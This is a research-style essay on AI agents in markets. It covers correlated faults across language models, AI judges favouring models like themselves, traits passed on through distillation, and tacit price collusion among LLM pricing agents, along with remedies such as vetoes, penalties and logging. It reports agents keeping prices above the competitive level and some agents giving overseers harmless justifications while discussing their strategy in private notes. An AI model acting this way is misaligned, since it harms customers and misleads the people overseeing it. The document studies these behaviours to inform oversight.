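Testing could also make providers' promises credible. In another of Erlei's experiments, human experts could choose the objective of the AI that served their customers. Without liability or verifiability, letting customers see the objective cut the share who chose a selfish AI from 53% to 11%. It also raised the share who chose an AI that maximised the joint payoff from 20% to 58%, and the market's efficiency from 52% to 74%. Customers could rely on what they saw because the experimenter controlled it. In a real market, a provider could advertise a selfish agent as fair unless somebody had tested it.

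Reputation might restrain sellers more if customers shared their experiences. The sellers in these experiments had a separate reputation with each buyer, so cheating one did not put off the others. Erlei cites a field experiment on repairs by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes, while customers' own attempts at diagnosis did not. But if customers rate how pleased they are, their ratings can reward flattery, so records of which repairs lasted would be more useful.

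A firm can also ask a rival for a second opinion. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, in their review of research on credence goods, list separating diagnosis from treatment among the arrangements that affect how sellers and buyers behave. If the agent that diagnoses the fault can't win the repair job, it has no reason to call a small fault large. At prices of 4 and 8, an agent that always bills for a major repair overcharges the firm by 4 on half its jobs, so an accurate second opinion would be worth up to 2 per job. A human expert would often cost more than that, but another AI model could read the same error logs very cheaply. The second opinion is worth much less if both models tend to misread the logs in the same way.

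## Shared training and model lineage as a source of common faults

A replacement agent, or a second opinion from a rival model, protects a principal only if it lacks the first agent's fault. The case for competition therefore assumes that agents' faults differ. Agents that never coordinate can still share faults if they learned from the same data, went through the same kind of training or descend from the same model.

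### Five providers and one shared cause

Suppose five providers sell purchasing agents, and each agent has a 10% chance of a hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five agents are faulty is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Suppose half of each provider's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a popular dataset that leaves out small suppliers. The shared cause is present with probability 0.05, and when present it makes all five agents faulty. Otherwise, each agent has a separate risk of about 0.053, which keeps its total risk at 10%. The chance that all five are faulty is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵, or about 0.05, which is 5,000 times the earlier figure. Adding more providers with the same exposure would not lower it. Even if the shared cause made up only a hundredth of each provider's risk, all five would be faulty with probability 0.001, a hundred times the figure for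 independent faults.

| | Independent faults | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's agent is faulty | 10% | 10% |
| The replacement for a faulty agent is also faulty | 10% | 53% |
| All five agents are faulty | 0.001% | 5% |

The shared cause hurts a firm that finds a fault and tries to switch providers, while a firm that picks one provider and never considers another faces the same risk in both columns.

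Different language models miss some of the same test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. All 37 got 160 of the questions wrong. If each model had independently missed as many as 70% of the questions, the expected number missed by all 37 would be about 0.02. Some of the 160 questions may be very hard or have a mistake in the answer key, so they may not all reflect a flaw in the models.

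### How comparison hides a shared vice

Relative performance evaluation has the same weakness. Suppose the maker of kitchen scales splits its order between two agents. A pulp shortage adds $4,000 to what each agent pays, and because both overlook small suppliers, each pays another $3,000 too much. One agent also makes a careless purchase that costs $1,000. The two bills differ by $1,000. Comparing them rightly removes the effect of the shortage, but it also removes the $3,000 that each agent wasted. The firm cannot tell from the bills alone how much of the extra $7,000 on each bill was bad luck.

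The contest still rewards escaping the shared fault, since an agent that found the small suppliers would beat its rival every month. That helps if some provider notices the fault and can correct it. If nobody notices, both agents look normal. Pooling results with other firms would not reveal the fault either if their agents shared it. The firm would need to compare its agents with something outside the group, perhaps an employee who buys one month's boxes without an agent.

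### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so researchers look for common faults in the questions that both get wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on such questions. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

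Random choice is a low baseline, because a good question has tempting wrong answers, and two people who learned from different teachers would often choose the same one. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that across 24 models, the largest pattern in the errors beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters, and that this pattern depended on a single small model. What remained after Ali removed the effect of letters on guesses was barely statistically significant, and came from that small model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Ali was testing whether errors cluster on questions that need the same knowledge, not whether two models choose the same wrong answer. But a shared habit of answering "C" when unsure would also raise Kim and colleagues' figures, even without any shared gap in knowledge.

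Shared failure remains under a stricter test. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran 38 models five times each on ten groups of tests. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. They then scored the pair's shared failures on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average score was about 0.14. Part of this excess may come from questions that are hard for every model, because the baseline does not fully correct for them.

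Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models fail together without seeing how they were built. They compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, as a zip program does. If two answers compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. After they corrected for how often each character occurs, pairs of models that shared the fewest patterns had about half as much correlated failure as pairs that shared the most (0.086 against 0.167). Similarity of meaning predicted almost nothing, with correlated failure of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends.

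A firm could use such a measure to choose a second provider, since the measure needs only samples of text. But the link between this kind of diversity and shared failure was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 when capability and meaning were held fixed. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models improves a group's results, or whether the measure works for agents that use tools.

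### When a model judges its rivals

A firm with no time to check two agents might ask a third AI model to compare them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. The paper measures similarity with CAPA, which starts from how often two models agree and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

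For example, suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 81.3% of questions, nearly always because both were right. The most they could exceed this by is 18.7 percentage points. If they in fact agree on 90%, they exceed it by 8.7 points, so their CAPA score is 8.7/18.7, or 0.46. Independent models score 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1. (The full measure also takes account of how much probability each model gives to every option.)

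Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. A model's marks correlated with its similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. This was largely because better models were also more similar to the judges, but a correlation of 0.35–0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

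Kim and colleagues found a related error, in which a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated more accurate models, because it marked them down where they were right and it was wrong. A firm that relied on such a judge could therefore miss a fault that the judge and an agent share, and reject an agent without it.

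### Are stronger models more alike?

On multiple-choice tests up to early 2025, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' estimates for Helm imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong, while two models one standard deviation more accurate would do so on 74%. Sharing a company added only about two points. On the Hugging Face data, greater accuracy added about five points and a shared company nearly seven.

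Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with capability. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Some of the overlap in models' errors may still be harmless. Strong models rule out the implausible options on a multiple-choice test, so when two of them err, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer. A mistake in the answer key would also increase the measured overlap, because good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

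The evidence from 2026 is less direct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74–0.82, even though three different companies built them. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event misleads every forecaster in the same direction. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all got the same 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems wrong. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every question, each model would have to be wrong about half the time to produce that many shared errors, which is no better than guessing.

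Weaker models can also resemble one another closely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far ten models departed from the desired response on 62 tasks. In the group of models that departed furthest, the deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for question difficulty. Together, these results do not show that capability makes models more alike on every kind of work, and few of them cover the models that firms were using by late 2026.

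Similar wording is weaker evidence of a common fault than similar mistakes are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found a river in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. The answers about time were also among the least varied of those for the 12 topics they tried.

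Schaeffer and colleagues mainly objected that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. They instead paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20–32% of these pairs still passed the original threshold for near-sameness. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so some real convergence probably remains. Neither study compared the models with people given the same prompts. A firm would also lose nothing if all five purchasing agents used the same metaphor for time.

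### Where the sameness comes from

Training data is the broadest source of common faults. All the major providers train on large parts of the public internet, so every model may overlook a supplier that has no website. Changing providers or architectures would not help. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that models with a different architecture, such as Mamba, may still make mistakes too similar to those of other models.

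Developers then use similar methods to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. They reward answers that human raters, or models imitating them, rate highly, and raters at different companies probably like similar things. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that researchers have most consistently identified this later stage of training as the main reason models' outputs lose variety. Goel and colleagues also found that the link between capability and shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The flattery that Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured in 11 leading models may be a common fault caused by this training. Someone who suspects one of these models of flattery and consults another will probably be flattered by that one too.

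Distillation links models more directly. A developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of an existing model, and the new model may pick up the old one's mistakes along with its skills. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, note that many open models learned to imitate GPT-4. A buyer may not know that two models are linked. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

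Companies also fine-tune the same published weights, training them further on their own data. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about eight percentage points more often if they shared a base architecture, controlling for company and accuracy.

Related models can pass on traits that nobody would find by reading the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model was told to be obsessed with cats but wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers alone sometimes became obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, but not when the teacher and student had different base models.

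If a purchasing service fine-tuned its agent on another agent's order records, its agent might therefore inherit a bias towards some marketplace, even if the service had deleted every mention of that marketplace from the records. This example goes well beyond the experiment, in which the researchers deliberately planted a simple trait. The 2026 paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, other training methods may not pass traits on in this way, though LoRA's low cost makes it attractive to smaller firms that adapt other companies' models.

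Products that run on the same model are the most closely related. Some open-weight models are each hosted by more than 20 companies, and a model has the same faults whichever company hosts it and whatever price that company charges. Models from different families do differ in some respects. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much adding them to a prompt changed a model's response. The rankings for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o-mini, correlated at 0.44, while those for models from different families were close to unrelated. A manipulative phrase that works on one family of agents might therefore fail on another, which would give a firm that uses both some protection.

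### Sellers who share one pricing model

Shared models can also produce high prices, even if the sellers never watch each other. Cao and Hu show how with a theory of two sellers who follow the advice of the same language model. In every round, each seller charges a high or a low price. If two high prices earn the sellers 1.5 times as much as two low ones, a seller's profits are:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
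|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, a seller earns more by charging the low price, so two low prices are the competitive benchmark.

The shared model has two parameters. Its *latent preference* is the probability that it is in a high-price mode in a given round. Its *output fidelity* is the probability that the advice a seller receives matches that mode. The mode is the same for both sellers, but mismatches occur independently for each. From time to time the provider retrains the model on the sellers' results. It compares average profits after high-price and low-price advice, and shifts the latent preference towards the mode whose advice earned more.

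With a latent preference of 0.5, the outcome depends on fidelity:

| Output fidelity | Average profit after high-price advice | Average profit after low-price advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.37 | 2.63 |
| 0.85 | 2.62 | 2.38 |

At a fidelity of 0.85, when one seller receives high-price advice, there is a 74.5% chance that the rival received it too. High-price advice therefore tends to arrive when both sellers charge high prices and do well, and retraining strengthens the preference for it. Either seller could still earn more by ignoring the advice and charging less, but the averages do not show this.

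The fidelity threshold is (1 + √((2 − *r*)/*r*))/2, where *r* is the ratio of the profits from two high prices to those from two low ones, so it is 0.789 when *r* = 1.5. Retraining always leads to low prices below the threshold, but above it high prices can also become stable, depending on the model's initial latent preference. With a fidelity of 0.85, a latent preference that starts below 0.154 falls to zero, while one that starts higher settles at 0.846. At that level, each seller charges the high price in about 74% of rounds, and the occasional low prices make the pattern harder for a regulator to detect. With perfect fidelity, both sellers end up always charging high prices.

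Businesses raise fidelity through ordinary caution. A business that wants consistent advice will reduce the randomness in the model's output, and one that trusts the advice will seldom override it.

Infrequent retraining can also make high prices more likely. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each retraining schedule, starting from a latent preference of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.85. When the provider retrained after every round, 15% of the simulations ended in high prices. The share rose to 70% with retraining every four rounds, 95% with every 16 and 100% with every 64. Results from a few rounds are noisy, and chance can push the preference so low that it never recovers. Larger batches average out this noise. They would keep prices low just as reliably if the preference had started below 0.154, so the effect of infrequent retraining depends on what the model learned beforehand.

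This is closer to a common fault, except that the sellers benefit and their customers lose. It involves no explicit agreement, and it differs from tacit coordination because neither seller reacts to the other. Purchasing agents might similarly drift toward behavior that harms their own principals. If a provider trained its model on which agents kept their contracts, and firms judged agents only by comparison, two copies that searched less at the same time would both keep their contracts.

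The theory makes the strong assumptions that there are only two sellers and two prices, and that the provider learns how profitable its advice was. The shared mode is also questionable, because random variation in a real model's answers would usually be separate for each query, even though all queries use the same weights. The sellers would share a mode only if something common to both, such as the same market news in their prompts, determined it.

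Jo, Wilson and colleagues reach a compatible result in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025), using a different theory in which firms use algorithms to set a separate price for each customer. Consumers are worse off the more the algorithms' predictions correlate. Cao and Hu add in a revised version of their paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), that using different providers or ignoring some of the advice pushes prices back towards the competitive level. However, the models may have to differ in more than size, since a larger and a smaller model could still keep prices high together in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026).

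Similarity between agents also causes problems when they would do better to act differently, for instance if every firm's purchasing agent orders from the same small supplier on the same day. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that in a class of such games, agents that start identical and learn in the same way settle on a worse outcome than varied agents could reach. Differences between the agents help only when they exceed a certain threshold.

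### When shared training helps

Shared training can spread good conduct in the same ways. If one developer finds a way to make agents report their mistakes honestly, others can copy the method, and a model distilled from an honest one may be more honest itself. We should also expect agents that are right to agree. The market alignment condition, for example, holds easily if every provider's goal is already close to the user's.

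A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows that accuracy can matter more than variety. They had 20 language models score 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated hiring with one vacancy at each firm. The firms did worst when they all used the same model, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired by anyone. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies, even though these models' mistakes were more alike than those of models chosen at random from the whole set.

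Applicants had more mixed results. In a simpler version, 20 firms used models chosen at random and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen people at random. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to the job. But in the full hiring market, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the few applicants it ranked highest had several offers to choose from.

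Developers may sometimes be able to get variety without giving up accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. It also summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory, in which a shared method looks best to each decision-maker but its correlated failures leave everyone worse off. A firm that picks the most accurate agent has little reason to consider how many others have picked it too.

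Variety among agents is worth more to a principal that can judge their work. Suppose five providers offer purchasing agents, each with an independent 10% risk of a fault. All five then adopt a training method that cuts the risk to 2%, but any fault that remains affects every agent. A firm that cannot recognise faults keeps whichever agent it has, so its risk falls from 10% to 2%. For a firm that can recognise faults and switch easily, the risk of having no sound agent available rises from 0.001% to 2%.

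## Price coordination among AI agents that exchange no messages

A firm can choose among five sound agents, all built differently, and still gain little if those agents have stopped competing. The case for competition therefore assumes that agents act independently. Most of the evidence on this assumption comes from experiments in which selling agents set prices in a simulated market and learn about each other only from prices and sales. In such a market, the maker of kitchen scales would be the customer buying boxes from suppliers that have each delegated pricing to an AI agent.

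### The patience condition

Suppose two box suppliers both charge a high price. Either could cut its price, take most of the orders and earn more today. It has a reason to hold back only if it expects the other to respond, and if the later losses outweigh today's gain. The choice depends on three profits per round:

- *C* is what each seller earns while everyone keeps the high price.
- *D* is what a seller earns by undercutting while the others keep the high price.
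- *N* is what each seller earns at the competitive benchmark, where every seller does the best it can in a single round.

A seller's patience, *δ*, is the value it places now on one dollar of profit in the next round. Assume that after any cut, all sellers charge the competitive price forever. A seller that keeps the high price gets *C* in every round, which is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A seller that cuts gets *D* once and *N* from then on, which is worth *D* + *δN*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the high price is at least as good when

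*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*)

For example, Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a market with four sellers whose products differ slightly and cost 1 to supply. Each seller earns 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05, which maximises their joint profit, and 0.08 at the competitive price of 1.33. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. The condition gives (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or 0.54, so a seller that values the next round's profit at 54% or more of this round's has no reason to make that cut. (A cut to about 1.60 would earn slightly more, which raises the threshold to 0.56.)

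The formula is simpler if *n* sellers offer identical products and customers always buy the cheapest. If the monopoly profit for the whole market is *M*, each colluding seller earns *M*/*n*. A seller that cuts its price by a cent gets nearly all of *M*, and competition drives profits to zero. The threshold is (*M* − *M*/*n*)/*M* = 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty.

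More sellers make collusion harder, but agents that change their prices every day can easily meet even a required discount factor of 0.95. A dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today, unless the market is likely to disappear overnight. Meeting this condition means a high price can last, but not that sellers will find it, because competitive pricing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. Human cartels usually settle on a price by talking, and AI agents that can exchange messages might do the same. Without messages, the agents have to reach and maintain a high price by watching the market.

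### From learning programs to language models

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can coordinate prices without exchanging messages. They used Q-learners, which try out prices, track how profitable each has been in each situation, and gradually come to favour the best. According to Lee, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, to punish a rival that cut its price, and then to return to the high price. Lee also cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

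Q-learners need very long training, which limits their use in a real business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested agents that need no such training. According to Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, pairs of agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

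Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions. In one, they told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability, and in the other, they noted that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, and were substantially higher with the first. They then rewound some finished runs and inserted worries about a price war into an agent's notes. Prices rose, so such worries seem to be partly responsible for the high prices.

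### Unequal sellers and larger markets

These experiments usually used identical sellers, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested sellers that differed from one another. Its sellers were agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers set each agent's patience by writing a number into its prompt, usually 0.95. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and ended a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

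With two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Two patient agents settled at 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to care only about the current round settled at the competitive price.

When one agent was patient and the other cared only about the current round, the average price was 10% above the competitive level. In theory, a single seller with no patience should bring the price all the way down to the competitive level, since nothing deters it from cutting. In the experiment, the impatient agent did lower the price, as the patience condition predicts, but it removed only about half of the excess.

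Unequal data reduced the excess to 7%. Here one agent saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own results. The paper extends the patience condition to cover this case. If a seller's rival notices a price cut with probability *ρ*, the seller's patience must be at least

(*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*))

With the profits from the four-seller example, the patience threshold rises from 0.54 to 0.70 if a price cut has an even chance of going unnoticed. If nobody would ever notice a cut, the threshold rises to 1, which no realistic amount of patience can meet. In one typical run, the agent with less data held its price at 1.60, and the other learned it could charge 1.55 without provoking a response.

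A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price. A 32B model and a 14B model still reached a price 21% above the competitive level, although they took more than twice as many rounds to settle. The larger model changed its price less often early on, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

The researchers also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they measured all of these against the competitive price for two sellers. That price falls as sellers enter, so a fairer comparison uses the competitive price for each market:

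| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Competitive price for this many sellers | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

The five-seller price is the average of the lowest prices in the final round, because those markets never settled. Competition among five agents was therefore considerably weaker than one would infer from the 3%. The three-seller result is also surprising, since 2.00 is the monopoly price for a market of that size. That price may have been easy for identical models to choose because it is a round number and exactly twice the cost.

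The paper repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Inequality again lowered prices, to 36% above the competitive price with unequal patience and 42% above it with unequal data. The more capable model also priced less profitably. Its two patient agents averaged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. At 2.31, the market's demand formula gives each seller only about 7% more profit than competing would, compared with about 50% more at the monopoly price.

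### What the agents can see

A company that deploys a pricing agent decides what information the agent receives and how often it acts. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that these decisions can determine whether prices end up high or competitive, even within the same type of market.

The researchers' main market had two sellers of an identical product, and the cheaper seller made all the sales. Such a market usually produces fierce competition, and most of the standard learning programs they tried eventually reached competitive prices. The researchers then tested language-model agents in two set-ups. In the first, each agent set a price every round after reading the full recent history, including its rival's prices. In the second, each agent read only a summary of its own results and chose a spread of prices to use over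 the next 25 or 50 rounds. Customers kept 15% of the gains from trade in the first set-up and 95% in the second.

Using slightly different products this time, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time to find the cause. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agents chose a spread of prices instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices cut the excess roughly in half, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

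In the first set-up, 94% of the agents' notes referred to the rival in some way, for example by writing about avoiding a price war, compared with 34% in the second, where agents mostly wrote about which of their own prices had made money.

Hiding prices may work less well when the agents have different set-ups. In one market, an agent with full information faced an agent that could not see its rival's prices. The better-informed agent kept returning to a high price, while the other learned from its own sales that it could charge a lot and still win customers, and earned 71% of the profit towards the end. The average price was lower than when both agents could see prices, but still well above the competitive level. Each test of mixed set-ups was run only once, so this result shows what can happen but not how often.

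### Mixing model families

Box suppliers would probably buy their pricing agents from different companies. Lee tested this case with the cheapest model from each of four providers, set to do as little reasoning as possible. Each market had four sellers, and Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The agents saw the last 20 rounds of prices.

The table shows the average price and the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers achieved. At 0% they earned the competitive profit, and at 100% the monopoly profit.

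| Sellers | Gain achieved | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

GPT's score was negative because its agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. A regulator who looked only at profits would miss this harm to customers.

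Mixing models made no reliable difference on average, and which models were in the market mattered more. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped moving, except in markets with GPT. Markets with Gemini tended to stop at a higher price because they had started higher. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level. In the two-model markets, Gemini earned less than its Claude or DeepSeek rivals, which charged a few cents less and took more of the sales.

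These results can be reconciled with *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, which recommends diversity as a protection, because the two experiments varied different things. Unequal patience and unequal data give one seller a reason or an opportunity to undercut, whereas running on a smaller model or a different provider's model does neither by itself. On this reading, diversity lowers prices when it changes how an agent responds to its rivals, and the number of model providers in a market is a poor guide to whether it does.

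The results conflict more on how the number of sellers affects coordination. In one study, four DeepSeek agents charged much less than three did, yet four Claude agents in Lee's market came close to the monopoly profit. Bichler and colleagues saw four fully informed agents hold the highest permitted price from round 74 onwards, although three such agents had kept undercutting each other. Bichler and colleagues' results came from single runs, but together with Lee's they are a reason not to assume that having four sellers prevents coordination.

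### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Tacit coordination requires agents to react to each other, so a high price alone does not prove it. In the patience condition, a seller avoids cutting its price because the others would punish the cut. If they wouldn't, the price may be high for another reason, such as a habit the agents share.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether AI sellers punish a rival for cutting its price. They copied a running market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers used to generate their answers. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, then compared the other agent's next prices in the two versions. A seller that only maximised its current profit would match part of the cut, so a response counts as punishment only if it lowers the price further than that.

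Of the nine language models tested as pricing agents without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly higher than under competition.

Many of the other models seemed to follow fixed rules or to react to the size of the numbers they were given. Tran and Yu expressed all prices in a unit ten times larger, which should make no difference, but six of seven agents then priced higher or lower relative to the competitive and monopoly levels. Several models wrote about price wars but never started one.

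Lee's results are consistent with this. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. Claude agents did so only 18% of the time. The identical opening prices look more like a shared fault than coordination. Four copies of one model start at the same price because they are identical, without the agreement that human sellers would need.

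The earlier experiments are still relevant, because an agent that fears a price war may keep its price high even if its rival would never start one. The test with inserted notes suggests that such fears do raise prices. But high prices that depend on this fear are fragile, because any seller that discovers its rivals will not retaliate can safely undercut them.

Tran and Yu also trained small models by trial and error, and showed how hard it is to tell agents that match price cuts from agents that don't. They trained some copies against a rival that always repeated the copy's last price. These copies learned to keep prices high but did not respond to cuts. Other copies trained against a rival that kept undercutting them, and most of these learned to match its cuts. When the researchers paired each kind of agent with a copy of itself, both pairs could settle at a price of twice the cost and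 earn about one and a half times the competitive profit, so a regulator comparing prices and profits would see no difference between them. A 10% price cut was profitable in the first pair but could lose money in the second because the other agent followed it, though this happened in only four of nine training runs.

### Instructions, vetoes and penalties

A simple remedy would be to tell agents not to collude, but in the tests with GPT-5-mini this pushed prices below the competitive level. Two patient agents given this instruction charged 1.04, barely more than the cost of 1, and at that price each would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit. No supplier would want to give its agent that instruction unless its rivals had to do the same, and a regulator would find it hard to check compliance.

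Other prompts have reduced collusion less, or not at all. Garra added a warning to the prompts of agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1, telling them that someone was monitoring the market. Among agents given the instructions that had produced the highest prices, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, still above the competitive level of 1.47. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. A prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

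Garra also tried deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits. The deduction grew with the chance of detection and with how much a seller had overcharged so far. The average price fell to 1.51, even though the agents had no information about the penalty except that high prices had become less profitable. Garra ran each condition only seven times. A real authority would also have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate.

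A reviewer could instead check each price before it takes effect. In a 2026 conference paper, *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three forms of oversight for pairs of pricing agents: logging prices without interfering, sending a price back once for revision, and vetoing it. The best method depended on the model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while a request for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three methods, apparently because it priced just under the limit.

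Reading the agents' explanations was not a reliable check either. Some agents gave the overseer a harmless justification while discussing strategy in their private notes, and sometimes the strategy did not appear in the notes either. Logs are still useful if they record behaviour as well as explanations. Bichler and colleagues recommend recording the model version, the prompt, what the agent saw and remembered, the price it recommended and any human override. An investigator could use this record to try to recreate the market and run the kind of test that Tran and Yu used.

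### Sellers that follow simple rules

Not every supplier will use an AI agent. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) proved that one seller returning to manual pricing can bring down a high price. In its model, the cheapest seller wins every sale. The AI agents start in an equilibrium, where none could gain by changing its strategy. One seller then switches to a simple learning rule that, over time, does almost as well as the best single price chosen in hindsight.

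If that seller was earning no more than the median under its old strategy, the average price in a market of *N* sellers can be at most (ln *N* + 1)/*N* of the maximum. That is 85% for two sellers, 52% for five and 33% for ten. Such a seller always captures a share of the market that does not shrink as the number of competitors grows. If the price stayed high, that share would be worth more than the seller earned before, so its old strategy could not have been an equilibrium.

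The protection disappears if the AI agents can recognise the switch and adapt to it, and the price can then stay high however many sellers there are. The kind of rule also matters. Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it otherwise. The agent matched the program's price from the third round, so both kept selling, and by round 21 both prices had risen to the highest permitted level.

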